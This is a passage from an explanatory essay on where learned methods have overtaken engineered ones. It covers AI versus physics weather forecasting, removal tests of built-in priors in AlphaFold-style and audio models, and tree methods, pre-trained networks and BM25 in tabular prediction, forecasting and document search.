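Small errors in the starting state grow, so since 1992 the main centres have also run ensembles, sets of forecasts that start from slightly different states. Jacob Carley of the US National Weather Service, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), says in WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026) that a forecast can use tens of thousands of processors and that a global forecast takes about two and a half hours.

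### What a learned model replaces

A learned model replaces the time-stepping. It takes the analysis as input and predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours later, which becomes the input for the next step. Huawei's Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026). It can forecast 31 hours ahead in three steps (24 + 6 + 1), so errors have fewer steps in which to build up.

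Learned models train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that scientists make by running one fixed version of a data assimilation system over decades of old observations. Most use about 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. ECMWF's *Farewell to the external AI models* notes that ERA5 is based on the 2016 version of the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the centre's physics model. The physics system therefore supplies both the training data and, usually, the starting state for forecasts. In *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, Jacobs reports that Daryl Kleist of NOAA attributes much of the learned models' gain in skill to training on analysis data.

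### Lead dates for single forecasts and ensembles

Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast became public in 2022. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, retested both on the weather of 2020, along with a third learned model, FuXi. GraphCast and FuXi had lower average temperature errors than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast, at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. All three had lower average wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times. Learned models therefore took the lead on average error in 2022, though for temperature that date depends on GraphCast.

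The usual measure, the root mean square error, favours cautious forecasts. Suppose tomorrow will be either 20 °C or 30 °C, with equal probability, depending on whether a front arrives. A single physics run forecasts one of these temperatures and is wrong by 10 degrees half the time, so its average squared error is 50. A network trained to minimise squared error forecasts 25 °C, which never happens. Its squared error is always 25, half the physics run's average, even though it has no more information about the front. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, call this an unfair advantage.

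Ensembles allow a fairer comparison because both sides forecast a range of outcomes. The standard score, the CRPS, is the average distance between the ensemble's members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. Lower scores are better. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues scored two Google DeepMind ensembles, GenCast (2024) and WeatherNext 2 (2025), on land temperatures in 2022. On forecasts three days ahead, GenCast scored 17% better than ECMWF's physics ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 scored 25% better.

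The raw physics ensemble is a weak baseline because weather services usually correct its output statistically before using it. A simple correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, improved its score by 14%. Against the corrected version, GenCast's lead shrinks to 3–4% and WeatherNext 2's to about 13%. Learned ensembles therefore took the lead in 2024 if the baseline is the raw physics ensemble, but they did not comfortably lead the corrected version until 2025.

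Learned and physics models differ far more in the computing needed to run them than in accuracy. NOAA's learned model AIGFS makes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing that its physics counterpart uses, according to CBS News' *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy*. Kleist points out that such figures leave out the computing used for training.

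### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Average scores are a poor guide to performance on rare events. Zhang and colleagues collected every case in 2020 in which a grid cell broke its 1979–2017 record for that month, finding 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. HRES beat all the learned models on these cases at almost all lead times. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin above or below the old record, as if there were a loose limit on how extreme their forecasts could be.

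Six months later, Zhang was also an author of the paper by Biegert and colleagues, which found that the ranking depends heavily on the score. They tested operational versions of the models on 2022. Their published rates for heat records convert into these counts for every 100 records that occurred:

| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
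| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

A score that counts only cases in which a record was broken ignores HRES's 99 false alarms. The learned models did better at longer lead times on a second score, which can penalise a false alarm three times as much as a miss. Neither weighting suits everyone. Based on these counts, HRES gives better heat warnings than Aurora for anyone willing to accept more than about 3.3 extra false alarms to catch one more record. For cold and wind, the break-even point is about two extra false alarms.

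Users could also issue a warning whenever Aurora's forecast comes close to the record. This might catch many of the records it misses, because Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. But when Zhang and colleagues varied the warning threshold for each model in an earlier study, HRES still caught more records at the same rate of false alarms. The two studies used different years and different versions of the learned models, and their disagreement remains unresolved for single forecasts.

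For ensembles, the evidence favours learning. Wessel and colleagues found that 39–45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. The statistical correction reduced the physics figure to 9–16%, so many of those misses occurred because the ensemble was too narrow, which is easy to fix. WeatherNext 2 still gave better probabilities for records, scoring 24% better than the raw physics ensemble, compared with 14% for the corrected ensemble.

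Even the list of records is uncertain. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analyses contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts against ERA5, neither the learned models nor the physics models led consistently. When they used readings from 5,778 weather stations instead, WeatherNext 2 beat the raw physics ensemble on records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. This is fairly strong support for the learned models, but it covers one variable in one year, and ECMWF has since raised its ensemble's resolution.

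### Storm strength, local rain and physical consistency

Learned models are better at predicting where a tropical cyclone will go than how strong it will be. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than ECMWF's physics ensemble did. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of ECMWF's analyses. Those analyses come from the same physics system, so the comparison may favor the ensemble. ERA5, the training archive, probably contributes to the problem, since its peak winds are even weaker.

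None of these four tests scored rainfall forecasts. Zhang and colleagues left rainfall out because ERA5's rainfall data has large regional biases. ERA5's grid cells are about 30 kilometres wide, too coarse to show individual thunderstorms. GraphCast did predict Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because its training data included similar weather elsewhere. Google says its newest model, WeatherNext 3, produces forecasts as fine as 5 kilometres and improves rainfall forecasts by 60% (dpa-AFX, *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts*, 2026). The 60% is measured against WeatherNext 2, so it doesn't show whether the new model beats a local physics model.

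Physical consistency depends partly on what kind of forecast a model makes. The 25 °C forecast in the example above is a good average but not a state the atmosphere could be in. Members of a learned ensemble don't have to be averages. After removing differences in strength, Chalumeau and colleagues found that the operational models reproduced the way a cyclone's winds and pressure vary together. WeatherNext 2 did so even though each variable is scored separately in its training. ECMWF nevertheless builds some physical constraints into its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Chantry (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, reports that these constraints substantially improved its rain forecasts.

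### What the agencies run

ECMWF made AIFS operational in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models for measures such as surface temperature, but the learned ensemble had a lower resolution and ran alongside the physics-based IFS. The centre is still investing in the IFS. In May 2026 it upgraded both systems and said the new IFS would improve forecasts of sudden, heavy local rain.

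In December 2025, NOAA introduced two learned systems, AIGFS and the ensemble AIGEFS. A spokesperson said the new models are not intended to replace the physics-based ones. MeriTalk's *NOAA Moves Weather Prediction Supercomputing to Google Cloud* reports that NOAA's move to Google's cloud, due to finish in December 2027, will support further improvements to its global physics models. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, is testing WeatherNext 3, but its *Exploring future forecasting* describes physics as the foundation of its forecasts and AI as a complement.

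NOAA shut down a well-known physics model, the North American Mesoscale model (NAM), in November 2026. WLRN's *NOAA shuts down longtime and at times controversial model* (2026) says that the NAM had run since 2005 and sometimes exaggerated storms. Its successor, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS), is also a physics model, so this was not a crossover to learning. The RRFS updates every hour, and its grid is fine enough to simulate thunderstorms directly.

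### Can the remaining physics go?

NOAA also runs a hybrid that pools 31 learned forecasts with 31 physics forecasts. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that the hybrid consistently beat either set alone in early tests. As with the ImageNet hybrids, the gain may come from combining two different systems, so it is weak evidence that physics contributes something learning can't. A stronger test would compare the hybrid with a pool of two separately trained learned ensembles of 31 members each.

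Other hybrids divide the work within a single forecast. Google's NeuralGCM uses a hand-written solver for large-scale air movements and learns the effects of smaller processes. The version that Wessel and colleagues tested had grid cells roughly 165 kilometres wide and produced no surface temperatures, so they couldn't include it in their main comparison. Researchers are also trying the opposite arrangement, in which a learned model sets the large-scale pattern and a physics model works out the detail. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) predicts that such systems will blur the distinction between physics and AI. If they become standard, learned models will have replaced physics models for large-scale forecasting but not for local detail.

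ECMWF's AI-DOP is the most direct test of whether a learned forecast still needs physics, because it uses none. It trains only on observations, without ERA5, and builds its starting state from the latest 30 hours of observations instead of an analysis. By November 2026, a prototype was running in real time and could produce a forecast within minutes of new data arriving. It uses only some of the available instruments, and ECMWF describes the approach as capable of "skilful medium-range forecasts", which is a weaker claim than saying it matches AIFS or the IFS.

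Until a system like this catches up, the agencies can't switch off their physics models entirely, because data assimilation needs a new short forecast every few hours. But they could stop running those models out to ten or fifteen days, so they will probably scale them back before retiring them.

| Part of the job | Verdict in late 2026 | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Global forecasts, average accuracy | Learned models lead, since 2022 for single forecasts and 2024 for ensembles | A corrected physics ensemble beats the best learned one at weather stations over a full year |
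| Record heat | Learned ensembles probably lead | The current, higher-resolution physics ensemble, once corrected, wins at stations over several years |
| Peak winds in tropical cyclones | Physics leads | A learned ensemble comes closer to observed peak winds over a full season |
| Heavy local rain | No crossover established | A learned model beats RRFS against radar and rain gauges over a full year |
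| Starting state and training archive | Physics-based assimilation leads | A model trained and started only from observations matches AIFS for a year |
| Global physics runs beyond the first day | Not replaced | ECMWF or NOAA stops producing them |

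## Checking which engineered assumptions survive inside learned systems

Even a weather model that learns only from observations uses a network that people designed, and that design favours some solutions over others before training begins. Such engineered priors can remain after learning has replaced hand-engineered rules and formulas. Researchers find out which ones a system still needs by removing them and retraining it.

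### What a convolution rules out

An engineered prior works by removing candidate solutions. Consider a grey picture of 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 in all, and a layer that computes one new number for each pixel. Ignoring the picture's edges, three designs need very different numbers of weights:

| Layer | Assumption | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | None about the layout of the picture | 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 |
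| Local, with separate weights for each position | Only the surrounding 3 × 3 pixels matter | 1,024 × 9 = 9,216 |
| Convolution | Only the surrounding pixels matter, and the same patterns matter everywhere | 9 |

The fully connected layer can compute anything the convolution can if training sets most of its weights to zero and repeats the same nine at every position, but it has to learn that pattern from examples. A convolution fits the same nine weights to 1,024 neighbourhoods in every picture, so it needs far fewer pictures.

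Convolution also makes a network less flexible. One convolution layer can't compare the left half of a face with the right half, or treat the top of a picture differently from the bottom. Each layer extends the network's reach by one pixel in each direction, so information needs 31 layers to cross this picture unless the designer shrinks the image along the way. If somebody scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way, a fully connected network would learn as well as before, while a convolutional one would do much worse.

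Learned systems still need some assumptions. Rezaee cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that a learner without assumptions about the data can't outperform all others across all possible tasks.

### How to run a removal test

1. List the assumptions in the inputs, the network, the training data, the training objective and any processing of the output.
2. Remove one and retrain. Let the system acquire the same knowledge another way if it can, for example from rotated examples instead of built-in rotational symmetry.
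3. Repeat this at several scales, enlarging the original system too.
4. At each scale, work out how much more compute or data the stripped-down system needs to match the original.
5. Remove parts that might do the same job together as well as separately.

The fourth step matters because the obvious measure can mislead. Rezaee proposes tracking the difference in loss between a general and a specialised system as their scale, N, grows:

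Δ(N) = L_general(N) − L_specialised(N)

Suppose a system's error is C^(−0.15) with a prior and 1.2 × C^(−0.15) without it, where C is compute. Without the prior, the system needs 3.4 times the compute to reach any given error. The difference in error at equal compute still falls from 0.2 at one unit to 0.025 at a million, so a shrinking difference doesn't show that scale is making the prior unnecessary.

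Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), by Brehmer and colleagues, as a case of networks without built-in symmetry catching up with those that have it. In that study, training on transformed examples largely closed the gap in how much data the two kinds of transformer needed. But the transformer with built-in symmetry kept its advantage in compute, by a similar factor at every budget tested. In Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's own force fields, that advantage grew with the budget.

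### AlphaFold: what the developers built in

AlphaFold2 learned its decisive knowledge from data, but Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a design full of biology and geometry:

- **Alignments.** The input includes the sequences of related proteins, lined up position by position, so that the network can spot positions that mutate together.
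- **A table of pairs.** The network keeps a set of numbers for every pair of positions in the chain. A protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries.
- **Triangle updates.** If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. The network therefore revises each pair's entry using the two other pairs that complete a triangle. This makes consistent distances easier to learn but doesn't enforce them.
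- **A structure module.** It treats each amino acid as a rigid body with a position and an orientation, and its calculations respect the fact that turning the whole protein doesn't change its shape.

The developers left out other chemistry. For example, they wrote no formula for hydrogen bonds, but the network learned to form them anyway. A hand-written force field removes impossible bond geometry from the finished structure, but this doesn't raise the accuracy scores.

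A test by Jumper and colleagues shows why the fifth step is necessary. They reran the network on the 2020 contest proteins without one of two large sequence collections, and average accuracy fell by 0.4 points on the 100-point GDT scale. Without the other, it fell by 0.7. Without both, it fell by 6.1, more than five times the sum of the separate losses, because each collection had been making up for the absence of the other. Accuracy barely changed for most proteins, but it changed by more than 20 points for a few. It drops substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than about 100 adds little. The researchers didn't retrain the network for this test, so a version trained on fewer sequences might lose less accuracy.

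### What AlphaFold3 dropped

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model without AlphaFold 2's rigid bodies or any built-in rotational symmetry. AlphaFold 3 starts from random atom positions and repeatedly refines them, a method known as diffusion. The developers wanted it to handle DNA, RNA and drug molecules, which are awkward to describe in terms of amino acids. They had also noticed that removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only slightly.

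AlphaFold3 kept the alignments but processes them in only four simple blocks of layers, then discards them. The 48 blocks that process pairs stayed largely the same. AlphaFold3 was more accurate than its predecessor on single proteins and on complexes, though it still did worse on proteins with few known relatives than on others. Because so much changed at once, the better scores don't prove that each removal was harmless.

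Some removals introduced errors. Many molecules have left- and right-handed forms, and AlphaFold3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4% of cases on a benchmark of proteins bound to small molecules, even though its input included correct reference structures. For this benchmark, the developers also divided a prediction's ranking score by 100 if the small molecule had the wrong handedness or overlapped the protein. They had removed hand-written chemistry from the training objective, but this penalty put some of it back in the rule for choosing among finished predictions. AlphaFold3 also tended to predict false structure in disordered regions. The developers greatly reduced this problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold to the training data.

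Narrower tests identify a part that the network can do without. AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 both perform triangle updates in two ways, by slow attention and by a faster multiplication. In *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025), Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues removed triangle attention and the single-sequence updates from an open AlphaFold3-style model and retrained it at three sizes. Their version matched or beat the original at each size, and the largest reached the same accuracy on 533 test structures with 66% of the training time. A transformer that updated only the sequence, and not the table of pairs, did worse at all three sizes for the same training time.

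Removing both kinds of triangle update is much more damaging than removing one. *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction* (2025) reports a large loss of accuracy when OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold2, skips both kinds, or when its pair table contains only zeros. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold2 was accurate with either kind alone, though it did better with both. The network evidently benefits from some way of relating three positions at a time, but the second kind of update is largely redundant in the newer design.

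### Folding proteins with an ordinary transformer

A more radical test came from Apple. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, removed the alignments, the pair table, the triangle updates and the built-in symmetry, and trained ordinary transformers of several sizes on randomly rotated proteins. These are average GDT-TS scores on two benchmarks:

| Model | CAMEO22 | CASP14 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
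| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 74.6 | 51.3 |
| SimpleFold, 360 million | 78.2 | 58.5 |
| SimpleFold, 1.1 billion | 79.3 | 60.7 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion | 80.2 | 63.9 |
| AlphaFold2 | 84.4 | 78.3 |

On the harder benchmark, the gap to AlphaFold2 shrank from 27 points to 14 as the transformer grew thirtyfold, which is what one would expect if scale can replace the missing priors. But the gains are slowing. Growing from 360 million to 3 billion parameters, about three doublings, added 5.4 points. At that rate, closing the gap would take another eight doublings, to roughly 850 billion parameters. This estimate is shaky because only the largest model had the biggest training set, and the comparison includes only one size of AlphaFold2.

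SimpleFold also depends on the priors it leaves out. Every version encodes the protein sequence with a separate 3-billion-parameter language model, which was trained on a large collection of protein sequences and so can supply some of the information an alignment would. Only about 2% of the largest version's training structures came from experiments. Nearly all the rest were predictions by AlphaFold2 and ESMFold, which both use a pair table. AlphaFold2 was also trained partly on predictions, but those came from a network with the same design. SimpleFold is good evidence that a trained network can work without these priors, but it doesn't show that anyone could train one without earlier systems that had them.

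### Pictures and sound

In vision, convolution's advantage faded as training sets grew. The vision transformer that caught up with it dropped the assumption that nearby parts of a picture should interact first, but kept the assumption that the same processing works everywhere. For example, if it cuts a 32 × 32 picture into 16 patches of 8 × 8 pixels, it describes every patch with the same weights, using 64 for each number in the description. Separate weights for each patch would take 1,024 across the 16 patches.

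Audio models have a different kind of prior in their input. A mel filterbank measures a sound's energy in a few dozen frequency bands, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. On a common version of the mel scale, the step from 100 to 200 hertz is as large as the step from 5,000 to about 5,700. Engineers fixed these bands in advance, and learned recognisers still commonly use them.

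Researchers can test this prior by making the bands trainable. In *LEAF*, Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021) trained the bands along with the steps that pool and compress the signal, and beat fixed mel filters across eight tasks that included speech, music and animal sounds. *Learning neural audio features without supervision* (2022) found a similar advantage when the filters were trained on unlabelled recordings. This evidence suggests that the fixed bands are convenient but that learning can improve on them.

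Trainable filters don't necessarily abandon the engineered prior. In *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023) compared filters before and after training to detect speech and identify birds. Performance improved overall, but the filters moved little from their starting values. The results also depended strongly on where the filters started, so training wasn't steering them all towards the mel scale. The engineers' choice survived mainly because the training procedure failed to move the filters far from it, which doesn't confirm that the mel scale was right.

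Learned front ends also kept the assumption that the same filters, fixed after training, can be applied to every moment of sound. This assumption is easy to overlook, and a removal test covers only the assumptions someone has thought to list. *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (2025) introduces a front end that adjusts its filters from frame to frame.

### Rezaee's case for relocation

Rezaee's August 2026 review covers 186 papers on nine kinds of data: tables, graphs, time series, images, chemistry, code, knowledge graphs, point clouds and protein structure. Rezaee asks whether general language models can replace specialised designs when they receive the data as text, and concludes that specialisation is "relocated rather than eliminated".

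The main evidence comes from separate research communities that restored structure to language-style models. Protein researchers added symbols for local three-dimensional shape to a sequence model's vocabulary. Researchers working on tables added a graph component, and chemists added graph tools back to models that no longer captured the rings and branches in molecules. Rezaee compared the communities' author lists and found no overlap.

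Some of the reviewed papers tested directly whether a model used the structure of its data. In one, rewording the description of a graph without changing the graph changed a language model's accuracy by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A strong counterexample in the review is MoLFormer, which was trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters and beat graph networks on several tests of molecular properties.

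Rezaee screened the papers alone. Another rater judged 240 records without seeing the screening rule's results. The rater and the rule agreed on 76.7% of them, against 50% expected by chance, so the usual agreement score is (76.7 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 0.53, where 1 is perfect. This is only moderate agreement, and Rezaee estimates that the rule discarded about 6% of the eligible papers in the pool. Of the 43 most important studies, 86% report too little to judge whether the competing systems had equal compute budgets. The evidence on protein structure comes from just two references.

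The review's question is a larger limitation, because a chatbot that reads a molecule as text differs from a transformer trained on molecular structures. The review therefore provides little evidence about whether scale removes priors in general. The claim that specialisation has been "relocated" is also hard to refute, since every working system makes some assumptions and a determined reader can always call one of them the old specialisation in a new place. The claim becomes testable if someone names, before the experiment, the component that will have to return.

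### Leftovers or foundations?

People who expect scale to beat hand-engineering can treat the surviving priors as the ones that nobody has yet had the data or compute to remove. Sutton listed convolution among the few things that modern vision systems had kept, and transformers have since dropped much of it. AlphaFold3 dropped its rigid bodies, and its successors can drop triangle attention.

The opposite reading is that learning removes the wrong and overly specific assumptions and keeps the correct, general ones, without which it would need impossible amounts of data. The shared weights in vision transformers, the pair table in AlphaFold, and search in chess programs all fit this reading. Chess programs still use search, even though learned evaluations have replaced the hand-written ones.

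AlphaFold3 is evidence against a rule suggested by the contrast between force fields and images, that exact assumptions survive in learned systems and rules of thumb don't. Rotational symmetry is exact for proteins too, yet the developers removed the constraint that enforced it, without apparent harm. This may have worked because most of the network operates on pairwise relations, which don't change when the molecule rotates. If so, another part of the design already accounted for the symmetry.

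Researchers could test whether a surviving prior is still useful or just a leftover by measuring how much more compute a system needs without it, over a wide range of scales. If the prior is a leftover, a system without it might need ten times the compute at small scale but should need barely any extra at large scale. If the multiple stays at ten, the prior gives a lasting advantage that a developer with enough compute could forgo. If the multiple keeps rising, doing without the prior takes proportionally more compute with every increase in scale.

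For AlphaFold, a fair version of this experiment would train networks with and without the pair table on the same experimental structures, leaving out any structures predicted by networks that already had one. SimpleFold had only about 160,000 experimental structures available, so the networks might run out of data before the one without the table caught up. In that case the pair table could remain necessary in practice for decades, even if unlimited data would make it redundant.

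## Where engineered methods held on in prediction: tables, time series and document search

Convolution helps with photographs because neighbouring pixels are usually related. A table of loan applicants could list age, income and postcode in any order, so neighbouring columns need not be related. For about 20 years, gradient-boosted decision trees, not neural networks, made the best predictions from tables.

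A decision tree sorts rows with yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds €30,000, and gives each resulting group one prediction. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain. Suppose the first guess for every house is the average price, €300,000, and one house sold for €400,000. The next tree puts that house in a group whose prices average €80,000 above the first guess. With a step size of one tenth, the prediction rises by €8,000, and the following tree is fitted to the remaining errors, including €92,000 for this house.

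Boosted trees are a learned method, because data determine both the questions in each tree and the predictions. People call them traditional because their design is simple and they depend on columns that somebody chose to record or calculate. Their competition with deep networks is related to the replacements in chess and vision, but here both methods are learned. Forecasting has both engineered and learned methods already in wide use, and document search has an engineered one, a word-matching formula called BM25.

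### Why trees beat networks on tables

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three tree methods with four neural networks on 45 datasets. They capped the main training sets at 10,000 rows and tried about 400 settings per method on each dataset. The tree methods predicted better at every tuning budget. Leaving out categorical columns, such as job titles, narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

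They then altered the data to find out why:

- **Irregular patterns.** Smoothing the training targets hurt the trees a lot and the networks hardly at all. The real targets evidently contain abrupt changes that trees can learn and networks tend to smooth over.
- **Useless columns.** Adding columns of random numbers hurt simple networks more than trees. Real tables have many columns of little use: boosted trees lost little accuracy when the researchers removed up to half of them.
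- **Mixed columns.** The researchers rotated the data, which replaces age and weight, for example, with 0.8 × age + 0.6 × weight and 0.8 × weight − 0.6 × age. A tree can no longer ask about age in one question. The trees fell behind the networks, while one simple network did as well as before.

The last result is the opposite of the one for molecules, where built-in rotational symmetry helped. Each column in a table usually means something by itself, and a network that learns equally well from rotated columns doesn't use this useful information.

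### A network trained on invented tables

In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) generated around 100 million artificial datasets from random networks of cause and effect, hid some of the answers in each, and trained a transformer called TabPFN to fill them in. A user gives TabPFN the rows of a real table that have known answers, along with the rows to predict. TabPFN then predicts the missing answers in one pass, without adjusting its parameters.

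On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat an ensemble of the strongest competing methods, tuned for four hours. TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the ensemble didn't, though Hollmann and colleagues found that using one didn't help the other methods. TabPFN's advantage also depended on two weeks of earlier training on eight graphics cards.

Decision trees are among the functions that generate TabPFN's artificial training data, and TabPFN fits abrupt steps well. This suggests that training examples can supply a bias that ordinary networks lack. People still design the generator, so some of the engineering has moved from the learning algorithm into the training data.

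### The standings by size of table

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 51 datasets that its maintainers keep updating. At launch, CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, ranked first under ordinary tuning. A neural network ranked first when each method could also combine the predictions of several of its tuned versions. On the smaller datasets, TabPFN led by a large margin.

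The September 2026 ratings in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) show a much larger change. The last three methods in this table had tuning and ensembling, while the pre-trained networks used their default settings:

| Method | 36 datasets, up to 10,000 training rows | 15 datasets, 10,000 to 100,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (pre-trained) | 1796 | 2293 |
| TabFM (pre-trained) | 1753 | 1986 |
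| TabICLv2 (pre-trained) | 1553 | 1689 |
| RealMLP (network trained on each table) | 1455 | 1608 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1372 | 1572 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1349 | 1600 |

These are Elo ratings, so only the gaps within a column matter. Based on those gaps, TabPFN-3.5 should beat the best tree method in about 92% of comparisons on the smaller datasets and 98% on the larger ones.

Prior Labs makes TabPFN and employs some of TabArena's maintainers, but the result doesn't depend entirely on TabPFN. TabICLv2, which comes from other researchers, leads the best tree models by 181 points on the smaller datasets. Its 89-point lead on the larger ones is within the margin of error.

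*Beyond IID* (2026), which also has authors at Prior Labs, is less favorable to pre-trained networks. TabArena picks its test rows at random, which suits an investigator looking for fraud among past transactions. But a bank that wants to stop future fraud needs a test on later transactions, and a hospital adopting a model needs a test on hospitals it has never seen. The study included such cases among its 142 datasets. At least one pre-trained network won or tied on 70% of the datasets, but older methods still led when the training set had more than 100,000 rows or when the test covered unseen groups. Pre-trained networks also appeared to struggle in tests on later data, but mainly because 57% of those datasets had more than 100,000 training rows.

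Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 now ranks first overall on this benchmark, although its models had access to a group label that the benchmark's usual procedure removes. Tuned ensembles of ordinary networks still do best on grouped data, on data from after the training period, and on very large tables. Boosted trees therefore lost their lead on small tables in January 2025 and on tables of up to 100,000 rows by mid-2026. On the largest tables, they now trail networks trained from scratch on each table.

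Practitioners may be slower to change what they use. The University of Freiburg counts over 3 million downloads of TabPFN, but downloads don't show whether anyone replaced a working system with it. Erickson and colleagues think practitioners prefer tree-based models mostly because the software for them is better written and maintained.

### Forecasting with simple formulas

Exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting formula, moves its estimate part of the way towards each new observation. If the estimate is 100, actual sales are 120 and the weight on the new observation is 0.3, the new estimate is 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 100 = 106.

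Statistical formulas held out well in the M competitions, a series of public forecasting contests. M4, in 2018, covered 100,000 series. Its winner, Slawek Smyl, combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network, while the entries that used only machine learning did worse than a simple average of statistical methods. In M5, in 2020, entrants forecast Walmart's sales, and the winner used boosted trees trained on many products at once. These results suggest that hybrids took the lead first and learned methods later. But the Walmart data came with prices and promotions, which most M4 series lacked, and that difference may partly explain why a learned method won M5.

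Transformers then appeared to take over long-range forecasting. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022) compared them with a model that computes each future value as a weighted sum of past ones. DLinear, a version that first splits the series into a trend and a remainder, beat the leading transformers of the time, including Informer and Autoformer. Because DLinear also fits its weights to data, the result favors simpler learned models rather than hand-written knowledge.

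The transformers had looked better partly because researchers compared them with older methods, many of which predicted one step at a time and treated each prediction as an observation when making the next. Errors compound this way. If each step adds 1% to the forecast, a forecast 96 steps ahead is about 160% too high. The transformers avoided this by predicting the whole period at once. *Effectively Modeling Time Series with Simple Discrete State Spaces* (2023) suggests that their success may have come from this change alone, and a linear model can also predict the whole period at once.

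### Removing the language model

Researchers next fed time series into language models trained on text. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) took three such forecasters and made three simpler versions of each. One version removed the language model, and the other two replaced it with a single small layer or block. They compared the versions on 13 datasets using two measures of error, which gave 26 comparisons for each forecaster. At least one simpler version beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

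These counts overstate the case against language models, because each comparison pitted the original against three simpler versions. If all four were equally good, the original would come first in a quarter of the comparisons and lose about 19 or 20, which is almost exactly OneFitsAll's record. In a direct comparison of the published errors for Time-LLM, deleting the language model lowered the error in 16 cases, raised it in nine and left it unchanged in one. The language model therefore added computation without a clear benefit, but removing it didn't reliably improve the forecasts.

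Whether language models help with forecasting is still an open question in 2026. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a larger re-evaluation that found they did help and attributed earlier negative results to the small scale of the tests. According to the survey, they are most useful when a forecast depends on text or on new kinds of events.

Networks pre-trained on numbers have a stronger record. Amazon reported in October 2025 that its Chronos-2 led three broad forecasting benchmarks. Prior Labs reports that on one of them, fev-bench, its TabPFN-3.5 beats its own specialised forecaster with no extra training on time series. Simple methods thus appear to have lost their lead on general benchmarks by 2025, though most of the evidence comes from the companies that make the networks.

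### Word matching against neural search

BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains. In a document of average length, with common settings, a word that occurs f times contributes

ln(N / n) × 2.2f / (f + 1.2)

N is the number of documents and n is roughly the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 1,000 of them has a weight of 6.9, while one found in 900,000 has a weight of 0.1. Each further occurrence of a word in a document adds less, so the second factor is 1 for one occurrence, 1.57 for three and 1.96 for ten. Longer documents need more occurrences for the same score.

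The formula treats "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as unrelated terms. A neural retriever can match them because it learns to turn texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when the texts are related. Such retrievers easily beat BM25 on the kinds of questions they were trained on. In 2021 Thakur and colleagues introduced BEIR, a collection of 18 search tasks, to test retrievers on unfamiliar material such as scientific claims and financial questions. Most retrievers that used one embedding per text scored below BM25 on average. The best system was a hybrid in which BM25 selected candidates and a neural network reordered them.

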